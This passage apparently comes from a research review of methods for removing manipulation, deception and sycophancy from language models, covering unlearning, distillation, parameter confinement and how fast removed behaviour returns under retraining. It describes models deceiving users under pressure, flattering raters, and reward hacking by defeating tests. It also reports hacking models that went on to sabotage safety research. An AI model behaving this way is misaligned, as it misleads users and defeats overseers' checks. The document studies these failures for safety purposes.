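Newer methods have improved the trade-off between forgetting dangerous knowledge and keeping general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still compares its method with RMU on WMDP, and reports lower scores on the dangerous questions and slightly higher scores on MMLU for models of 8 and 34 billion parameters. These scores do not show whether the knowledge returns after retraining. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) still list the rapid return of unlearned knowledge as a reason to test unlearning against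 an attacker.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh model

Retraining works so quickly because the old knowledge is still in the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to almost exactly match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. Judged by its outputs, it had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

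A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same English model's outputs, which is called distillation. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. Copying outputs passes on a model's behavior but not the unused knowledge left in its weights.

In practice, a developer has no perfectly filtered model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh one. They did the same with an arithmetic model, removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried, sometimes nearly to the rate of a model that had never seen the removed material. It helped less when the unlearning had been poor. In arithmetic, RMU had left the model with only 62% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep,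 and distillation helped less than it did with a method that had left accuracy at 80%.

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \lambda s N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $s$ sets its scale and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). More damage makes relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, with 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

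That last figure matters for persuasion, where labelling the whole training set is the main obstacle. But distillation removes only abilities that no longer appear in the teacher's outputs. A teacher that has unlearned Korean stops predicting Korean text, so its student doesn't learn the language. If the teacher had instead unlearned sales manuals, it would still predict editorials, reviews and solicitors' letters well, and the student would learn how to sound convincing from those predictions.

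### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Gradient routing, a method from 2024, decides in advance where a model will store chosen knowledge. In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. With gradient routing, the developer reserves some of the parameters and multiplies each update by a mask $m(x)$ of ones and zeros:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x).$$

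The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$ lists how fast the loss on document $x$ changes with each parameter, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient entry by entry. If the developer has labelled a document as manipulative, the mask is zero for every parameter outside the reserved group, so the document changes only that group. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues developed a successor based on the same principle in 2025.

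Confinement still depends on labels, but missing labels may harm it less than they harm filtering. Once the reserved parameters have started to handle manipulative text, they may also respond to unlabelled manipulation and absorb much of what the model learns from it. They could absorb honest persuasion in the same way, and removing them would then remove both. Nobody appears to have tried either method on persuasion.

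Confinement would also let a clean test of the proposal use less compute, because a single pretraining run yields one version of the model with the knowledge and one without it. An experimenter could then give both versions the same feedback training, using a reward model built from the complete version. Deleting parameters does some damage whatever they store, so the experimenter should also create a comparison model by deleting an equal number of parameters that store an unrelated subject.

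A cruder option is to leave a skill in place and block it when the model starts to use it. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) recorded the range of internal activity associated with a skill such as mathematics or Python, and replaced the answer with an error message whenever the activity fell within that range. For most tasks, performance on the chosen skill fell by over 80% and on other abilities by less than 10%. Mathematics and programming can be blocked separately because they occupy separate regions of the model's activity. Persuasive skill may have no region of its own, because it plays a part in almost any answer to a person.

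### Unlearning a behaviour

The September 2026 papers leave the model's knowledge in place and try to remove the behavior that draws on it. Tang and Khanna worked on deception, which they define as asserting something the model does not hold to be true. They used QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, both 32-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before answering.

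The researchers asked each model the same question in two ways. In one, they instructed the model to please the user, who then stated a wrong answer. In the other, the model saw only the question. They kept the cases where the model answered the neutral question correctly but agreed with the user's mistake under pressure. Together with some cases where a model lied in an assigned role, this gave 1,359 examples for the DeepSeek model and 2,760 for QwQ.

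Training the model to give its neutral answer under pressure almost eliminated deception, but it also taught the model to ignore its instructions. For example, the model no longer kept a surprise party secret when asked to. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge did not reveal the problem because those tests contain no such instructions.

Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the start of the model's reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to be swayed by it. PACT also trains the model on harmless instructions that it should still follow. The table gives results for the DeepSeek model first and QwQ second.

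| Method | Deceptive answers under pressure | Secrets kept, of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4% / 66.6% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 25.0% / 2.5% | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% |
| Copying the neutral answer | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% |

The 2.5% for negative preference optimisation on QwQ makes the method look more effective than it was. In 20 of 25 answers that the researchers checked, the model had dropped the false claim but still flattered users by telling them how close they were to the truth, which a rater might still reward.

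PACT also had the side effect of making the models agree less often with users who were right. When the model did not know the answer and the user suggested the correct one, QwQ's rate of agreement fell from 82% to 30%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 81% to 25%. In these cases the model cannot tell a correct suggestion from a false one, so deferring less to users reduces agreement with correct suggestions as well as false ones.

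The benefits went beyond the instruction used in training. Tang and Khanna ran further tests on the version that copies neutral answers. With no instruction to please anyone, agreement with users' mistakes fell from 8.8% to zero in QwQ and from 16.9% to 3.9% in the DeepSeek model. This test is closer to the sycophancy that raters reward, because raters do not usually tell a model to flatter them.

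The method applies only where the model knows the truth. If a model believes the limit in the landlord example is six years but says "two" because the user does, its answer counts as deception. If it doesn't know the answer and bluffs, there is no neutral answer to contrast with the bluff. Wen and colleagues' reading task may have mostly involved bluffing, since their model probably had to choose an answer and invent evidence for it.

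### Unlearning a persona

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed whole personas rather than pairing pressured and neutral answers. They tried five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) on six models with eight to 70 billion parameters. For each persona, the model answered the same questions twice, once when told to adopt the persona and once when told to adopt a desirable counterpart, such as "honest and supportive" for the sycophant.

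The average difference in internal activity between the two sets of answers gives a direction for the persona. The PACE method retrains the model so that its activity just before answering a persona prompt lies no further along that direction than for the counterpart. It also aligns the rest of the activity with the counterpart's. Another model then judged answers to new questions under reworded instructions. On the scale in this table, 0 means the sycophantic persona dominates and 100 means it is gone.

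| Model | Original | RMU | Negative preference optimisation | PACE | General ability, original → PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 10.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 21.0 | 69.0 | 79.6 | 68.7 → 68.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 74.0 → 71.6 |

RMU barely affected sycophancy, although it had worked very well on the biology test. Negative preference optimisation ranged from nearly perfect to useless, depending on the model. PACE also suppressed the hallucinating persona, with scores of 75.5 to 94.2, but answer quality fell in two of the three models.

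The suppression weakened when an attacker could try repeatedly. With five attempts per question on Llama, the score for suppressing sycophancy fell from 99.5 to 75.5. The main robustness tests varied the prompts but did not retrain the model, so they don't show how well PACE would hold up under later training. They also measured how hard it is to get the model to adopt a persona by asking, whereas a model that exploits raters does so without being asked.

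In both papers, the best results came from giving the model a replacement behaviour, which removing text about manipulation does not do. When Li, Shi and colleagues tested the two parts of PACE separately on Gemma, pushing away from the persona scored 18.3 and moving towards the counterpart scored 14.9. Doing both scored 59.2. This fits the pretraining experiments in which adding good examples did more than deleting bad ones.

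### When the model only seems to have forgotten

Unlearning can stop a model from flattering people by making it write nonsense. Li, Shi and colleagues found that a short run of the unlearning method RMU on Llama's impolite persona scored 75 out of 100 for forgetting, but the model's answers scored 1 out of 100 for quality, and the judge could assess only three of the 250.

In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) tracked this failure during training. They tried to make four models with about 12 billion parameters stop presenting two contested political narratives as credible explanations. One is that NATO expansion is to blame for Russia's war against Ukraine, and the other is that the United States exploits Taiwan and is likely to abandon it. The researchers saved a version of each model every ten steps. The useful versions came between the early ones, which had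 often hardly changed, and the late ones, which often repeated the narrative less only because their answers had become empty or repetitive.

To choose among them, Makovska and Fletcher multiplied the share of repetitions removed, $s$, by a penalty for the share of unusable answers, $g$:

$$\text{score} = s\,(1-g)^2.$$

The chosen versions removed 74% and 77% of repetitions when a prompt asked for the narrative directly, and 70% and 58% when a prompt presented it alongside a rival explanation. The researchers also counted refusals as failures.

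A model can be seriously damaged even when it does well on this score. One version of TAIDE-Gemma, a model adapted for Taiwan, got a perfect 1.0 on the Taiwan narrative, and its accuracy on a small set of MMLU questions fell by only 1.3 points. But its loss on answers it was supposed to keep rose by 4.77, which makes each token of those answers about 118 times less probable on average. A version of Gemma scored 0.98 on the same narrative, and its loss rose by only 0.10, which makes each token about 10% less probable on average.

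An experiment on rater exploitation could go wrong in the same way. If unlearning made the model refuse, ramble or contradict itself, raters would approve a smaller share of its wrong answers than before, and unlearning would appear to have worked. The experimenter would also have to check that the model gives as many correct answers as before and that raters still approve them.

### Feedback training as relearning

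If a developer removes a behaviour before feedback training, that training will still reward the behaviour wherever raters prefer a misleading answer, much as an attacker's retraining would.

Tang and Khanna's tests suggest that very little training might be enough to restore deception. By an automatic count, PACT had reduced deceptive answers to 2.9% in QwQ and 6.8% in the DeepSeek model. Ten training steps on deceptive answers raised these rates to 59.3% and 78.6%. Training on deceptive answers to ten questions not used in the unlearning raised deception just as much. By contrast, 100 steps on the model's own honest answers left deception near its reduced level in the versions they tested. The effect of further training therefore depends on what it rewards.

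The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested preferred agreeing with a user's mistake on a minority of prompts and preferred correcting it on the rest. But if ten deceptive answers can restore deception on unrelated questions, exploits rewarded on that minority could spread to the other prompts.

Relearning should be slower in feedback training than in Tang and Khanna's work, because they gave the model deceptive answers to copy, while feedback training can only reward answers that the model produces itself. This difference would not prevent relearning, since a model that deceives 1% of the time still produces about 100 deceptive answers in 10,000.

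The selection formula shows how strong the reward would have to be. If unlearning cuts the odds of an exploit by a factor of $k$, feedback training restores the original odds when

$$\frac{D}{\beta} = \ln k.$$

PACT cut the rate in QwQ from 66.6% to 1.0%, a 197-fold reduction in the odds. A $D/\beta$ of 5.3 would cancel that reduction. With the weak drift penalties that developers commonly use, a preference too slight for raters to notice could cancel it if training ran long enough.

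Tang and Khanna also tried to make the removal last by simulating 16 steps of the attack during unlearning. The hardened models withstood ten steps of deceptive training, but QwQ's resistance had failed by step 25, and the hardening made both models follow their instructions even less closely. Feedback training normally takes far more than 25 steps.

Removing the behaviour after feedback training avoids this problem, at least for a while. It also makes examples easier to find. Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that base models hardly ever drop a correct answer when a user objects, so a developer looking for this before feedback training would find few examples to put in a forget set. Deeb and Roger's result with birthdays is a weaker reason to wait, since it suggests that what a model learns late may be easier to remove.

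But removal at that stage may not last, because developers usually run feedback training more than once, and each new round could bring the exploits back. If the exploits had inflated the model's ratings, removing them would also lower those ratings, and a developer who relied on user approval, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, might conclude that the model had got worse.

Removing the knowledge before feedback training, unlike removing it afterwards, can prevent raters from rewarding exploits, if the removal is deep enough that the model never produces any. Filtering, distillation and confinement suit this better than RMU or PACT because they leave less knowledge for training to recover. With confinement, a developer could also keep the reserved parameters during feedback training and delete them afterwards. Deleting them would also remove any exploits that depended on them, but training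 might equally have stored the exploits elsewhere.

No published study appears to have trained a model on human ratings after any of these removals. An experimenter could take three copies of one model and unlearn manipulation before feedback training in the first, after it in the second, and not at all in the third, using the same raters for all three. A second round of feedback training would then show which removal lasts.

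Removal after feedback training also requires the developer to know which answers were exploits. Each example in the forget set is a wrong answer that raters approved, so someone with more time or expertise than the raters has to check the answers. The developer could also correct the ratings on these examples and add them to the reward model's training data, which would reduce the reward for exploitation. Unlearning would then be most useful for exploits that persist after the ratings are corrected.

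## What helpfulness and safety would lose

Knowledge of how people misjudge, misunderstand and give in to pressure also has honest uses. A model may need it to work out what a user means, teach or counsel someone, warn people about scams, and help raters notice their own errors. Filtering pretraining text would make the model worse at some of these tasks, and how much worse depends on which text it learns each one from.

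### Working out what a user means

Suppose the tenant in the landlord example gets this answer from a model: "You have six years from the date the deposit should have come back." The tenant moved in seven years ago and left last spring. She might count from the day she moved in and give up. A model that can predict this mistake can add that her six years began last spring.

Foreseeing it requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, believes, wants or feels. Psychologists often test this with a false-belief story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes out, and while she is away someone moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, you have to keep track of what she saw.

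Large language models pass the traditional versions of this test. But according to *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025), researchers mostly attribute this to the many copies of the tests in the training data, and scores fell when they altered the stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that newer reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, cope better with reworded prompts and altered tasks. They think these models find the right answer more reliably, but doubt that the models have acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

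*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. Its success varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than the participants' did, which may mean it relies more on word associations than on one general ability.

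The skill seems to need both a large model and a lot of training text. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested models at successive points in pretraining. Pythia models, trained on comparatively little text, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model did not improve, and the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved only late in the first stage of pretraining.

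More text does not simply make models better at tracking what people believe. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small OLMo 2 models did worse when a character's belief was false, while larger ones did worse when it was true. The larger models may have learned, in part, that characters in such stories tend to be wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested which kinds of text teach theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes such an experiment, and *Traces of Social Competence* calls for pretraining on data without the standard false-belief tests. Fiction and forum arguments are plausible sources, since people in them often misread and correct one another. If models mainly learn it there, removing sales manuals and psychology papers would do little harm, but removing persuasive writing in general could do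 a lot.

### Predicting a misunderstanding and causing one

It looks impossible for a filter to remove a model's ability to deceive people deliberately while keeping its ability to predict misunderstandings, which makes the proposal much less attractive. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, deliberately deceiving someone requires understanding that people can hold false beliefs. The foresight that lets a model clarify the tenant's starting date would also let it leave the date vague on purpose.

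However, rater exploitation need not be deliberate, so a model might mislead people without predicting their mistakes. Researchers could test this by damaging one ability and measuring the other, but no published experiment appears to have done so. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, a survey by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), describes work by Zhu and others, who altered a model's internal representations of beliefs and drastically changed its theory-of-mind scores. Testing how well the altered model persuades or deceives people would complete half of the experiment.

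Slater and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison, because each task also came as a set of questions about what the characters believed. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Predicted the beliefs | Created the beliefs | Created them where it had predicted correctly | Created them where it had not |
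|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

Three of the models were far better at predicting false beliefs than at creating them, so a model can have much of the useful ability with less of the dangerous one. But that gap may come from the difficulty of planning several moves at once, and GPT-5 did not show it. GPT-5 also created the right beliefs in 73% of the tasks where it had failed to predict them, although some of those failures may have been slips. The characters were much easier to deceive than people, because they always went where the model sent them.

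*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer split with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target first prefers a second proposal, but would switch to the persuader's after learning two specific facts and would choose the third after learning all the facts. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, then reveal some facts and hold back others.

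The first target was a program that changed its choice only when the facts justified it. The researchers then used people playing a role with assigned values, and finally people acting on their own values. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
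| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People, assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People, assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People, own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People, own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued, it did no better than chance, but it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did. When people's assigned values were hidden, o3 asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game and stated 4.4 facts, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. What it told people would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games.

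Some of this happened because human targets volunteer information that the program withheld. The samples were also small, with 18 to 62 games in each condition with human targets, after the researchers excluded more than half of the games. With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when o3 had access to what the target knew and valued.

Still, the result is a problem for the proposal, because a filter that weakened theory of mind would make a model less helpful but might leave it able to persuade by presenting many facts. That method also seems to explain much of the persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Knowing the target's mind helped o3 a great deal against the program, but a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will score it.

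Tang and Khanna removed deception and checked what else changed. When they trained QwQ to copy its neutral answers, its reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in 34% of cases, down from 99.8%. The model became more honest partly by ignoring the user. PACT kept the figure at 99.4% with almost as little deception. A developer can therefore remove a deceptive habit without losing the attention to users that helpfulness requires. But deception returned so quickly with retraining that the model must still have been able to deceive.

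### Teaching, counselling and negotiation

A good teacher guesses which wrong idea lies behind a pupil's mistake. A counsellor judges when someone is ready to hear something unwelcome, and a negotiator works out what the other side would accept. *AI Deception* (2025) lists education and negotiation among the constructive uses of persuasion.

Moore and colleagues' game shows how influence can benefit the person being influenced. Some games contained a proposal that suited both players better than the target's original choice. When the targets were people with assigned values, they never chose worse than the program would have after the same conversation, and they chose better in 19% of games. A model that could not persuade anyone would have left those targets with their original choice.

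Honest work can also involve saying untrue things. A model might play a difficult customer so that a trainee can practise, argue an assigned side in a debate, or keep quiet about a surprise party. Tang and Khanna tested six categories of such requests with 60 prompts. Copying neutral answers ruined secret-keeping, but the other five categories, including role-play, fiction and arguing an assigned side, stayed intact in every version they tested. This kind of damage can be easy to miss because it is narrow.

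These tests used a finished model that had read plenty of fiction, debates and sales talk. A model that had never read them might do worse in all six categories. Nobody appears to have measured how well a filtered model teaches, counsels or negotiates.

### Recognising scams and manipulation

Suppose a user pastes in a text message, apparently from their bank, with instructions to move their savings to a "safe account" within the hour. The model can warn the user only if it recognises the scam, and it may have learned to do so largely from text that a manipulation filter would remove.

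The best-known evidence for this worry concerns toxic language. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered toxic text out of two large pretraining datasets. The resulting models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. A model trained on data filtered for quality was also worse at identifying toxic text, and it wrote more of it. Li and colleagues, whose models represented toxicity more distinctly after training on 4chan data, point out that toxicity filtering also lowered question-answering scores in most of the subjects Longpre and colleagues tested.

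Neither group studied manipulation, so the parallel is an inference. It seems reasonable for scams, which follow recognisable scripts much as abuse uses recognisable words. It is weaker for a misleading argument about tenancy law, because a model could learn to spot the faulty reasoning from ordinary text.

Subtler manipulation is already hard to detect, and out of context a manipulative reply can read like ordinary advice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studied AI assistants that target a customer's vulnerabilities to pursue a hidden goal. The simplest detectors, which weigh the words in a reply, averaged 63.7% accuracy across replies from five models. Adding the customer's message lowered this to 62.3%.

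Knowing what a speaker wants should help a model detect manipulation. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogue, cites work in which prompting a model to consider the speaker's intent improved detection. Inferring intent uses theory of mind, so a filter that weakened theory of mind could also weaken detection, even if it left every page about scams in the training data.

The loss would be difficult to measure because people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model judge whether conversations contained any of eight manipulative cues. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but agreed with a different set of human judgements only 57.3% of the time. *CogManip* (2026), which tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios with an automated judge, acknowledges that identifying covert manipulation is partly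 subjective. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes whether someone is using a manipulative tactic from whether using it is wrong. It also criticises earlier work for relying on simulations and debates, when covert manipulation is most likely to reach many people through everyday questions.

### Helping raters notice their own errors

A model could help a rater by pointing out that a confident answer cites no sources, or that the rater has scored hedged answers lower all morning. It would learn to do this from papers and guidelines that are also the most direct guide to exploiting raters. For example, a rating tool could use Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive answers to flag those that need a second look.

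No published study appears to have tested whether a model trained on text about raters' errors is better at helping raters avoid them. An experimenter could show two groups of raters the same wrong answers, giving one group notes from a model trained on this material and the other group notes from a model trained without it. If raters approved 65% of the wrong answers in one group and 55% in the other, about 370 judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

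The loss may be small, because a lot of useful help requires no psychology. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in the passage would probably have helped evaluators more than advice about overconfidence. Running more tests would have exposed many of the errors in programs. Knowledge of raters matters more when there is nothing to look up or run, as with advice about a quarrel between friends.

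### When a model lacks the context to see a fault

A different objection, about reward hacking, came up in online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, the experiment in which Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a model's training text. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can run.

According to this argument, a model that has never read about reward hacking will probably try it less often, but training rewards are imperfect, so some hack will eventually earn a high score and be reinforced. A model that knows how people regard the hack, and when they would object to it, can interpret it correctly. Without that context, the model may draw the wrong lesson about how to behave in general and may be less likely to correct itself. Similarly, a model that had never read about flattery might flatter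 raters less at first, but once ratings had taught it to flatter, it might behave worse than a model that understood flattery.

The evidence that context matters comes mostly from a technique called inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes experiments by MacDiarmid and others in which models that learned to hack coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere.

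Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that only a hack could pass, and hinted at the hacks in its instructions. They then scored misbehaviour on ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a financial offence. Models that had learned to hack misbehaved more than models that had not, but those with an added instruction that hacking was acceptable scored about the same as the models that had not.

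The researchers next tried to supply the same context before the coding tasks, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had learned to hack without these documents. Its average misbehavior scores per training run ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

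The documents also sped up hacking, with nearly every run hacking within 10 to 15 steps. This fits the claim that reading about a trick makes a model quicker to try it, though the documents praised the hacks as well as describing them. Ordinary runs that learned to hack eventually did so almost 100% of the time too, so having less knowledge only delayed their hacking.

The evidence is less favourable to the claim about missing context. Jose and Stastny think that reward hacking spreads to bad behaviour because pretraining text itself links the two. In a further experiment that supports this, they wrote documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right. Neither reward hacking nor the documents alone made the model's ethical answers more consequentialist, but the two together clearly did.

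If models learn such links from text, filtering might prevent the spread. A model that had never read that flatterers are dishonest could learn to flatter raters without becoming dishonest in other ways. It could also treat flattery as ordinary good manners and flatter everyone, in which case the objection would be right. These experiments cannot show which would happen, because they all added documents to a model that already knew about reward hacking. A direct test would pretrain one model with text about reward hacking and another without it, then reward both for hacking and compare them once they hacked equally often.

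The benefit of inoculation prompting is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and they report that Golechha and others at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

If it does help to tell a model that flattering the rater is acceptable in a particular exercise, filtering could interfere, because the instruction means little to a model that does not know what flattery is or why people object to it. Filtering could also interfere with the method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which labels training examples by how they were evaluated so that a model can learn how weakly checked behaviour relates to the behaviour developers want. Two small experiments gave the method some initial support. It would probably work best on a model that understands how a hurried check differs from a careful one, and a filter for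 material on raters would remove some of the text that explains the difference.

### Removing only the manuals

The simplest way to limit these losses is to remove manuals of manipulation and material on raters, and keep fiction, debate and fraud warnings. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) was built to make a similar distinction, between web pages that discuss a harm and pages that are themselves harmful. Judged against labels from another automated system, it would catch 81 of every 100 harmful pages and wrongly flag about 11 harmless pages. A version for manipulation might keep most of the fraud warnings that banks publish.

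A filter this narrow would do little harm to helpfulness or safety, but it would also do little to reduce rater exploitation, because most documented exploits seem to need only skills that ordinary writing teaches. It would still remove the material most useful for helping raters. A model that had read only the warnings might also fail to recognise a new scam that no bank had yet described, though the manuals wouldn't help much with that either.

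### Supplying the knowledge to trusted users

Developers could instead filter the training text and restore the knowledge for people who have a good reason to use it. A fraud investigator could use a filtered model with the relevant manuals in its prompt, or an unfiltered version of the same model. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test suggests that a filtered model can use facts from its prompt, and o3's jump from 6% to 65% shows that information about a target can make a large difference.

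However, ordinary users most need a warning about a scam when they do not suspect one. They will not ask for special access, so the version of the model they talk to has to recognise the scam unaided. A manual in the prompt may also be a poor substitute for training on thousands of examples.

Restricting access is difficult too, because a fraudster can paste a manual into any chatbot. And if developers used ratings from the investigator's conversations in feedback training, the model would again learn to please raters with the manuals in its context. No published study appears to have tested restricting access to knowledge of manipulation.

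### Keeping an informed model to check answers

A developer could also keep two models, a filtered one that writes answers and an unfiltered one that checks them. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument better than the other two replies do, because the model that writes the answers has little information about the check it has to pass. The checker could also look for scams in users' messages and advise raters.

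How much the checker would help depends on its accuracy and on how common manipulation is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are manipulative, and the checker is equally accurate on manipulative and harmless answers.

| Checker's accuracy | Manipulative answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64%, like the word-based detectors | 32 | 342 | 9% |
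| 95%, like Akbulut and colleagues' judge on clear examples | 47 | 49 | 49% |

Even the better checker would be wrong about half the answers it flagged, and real conversations contain fewer clear examples. Developers could have experts review the flagged answers, which would be practical for 96 in every 1,000 but much less practical for 374.

How the developer uses the checker's verdicts also matters. If the verdicts only block answers, the filtered model learns nothing from them, but any manipulation that gets through will be the kind the checker misses. If the verdicts become part of the training reward, the model will learn to produce that kind, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when it switched from making false claims to talking users out of their bookings. The checker may also have been through feedback training with its knowledge of people intact. If so, it could have learned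 to write explanations that raters find convincing, including explanations of why a bad answer is fine.
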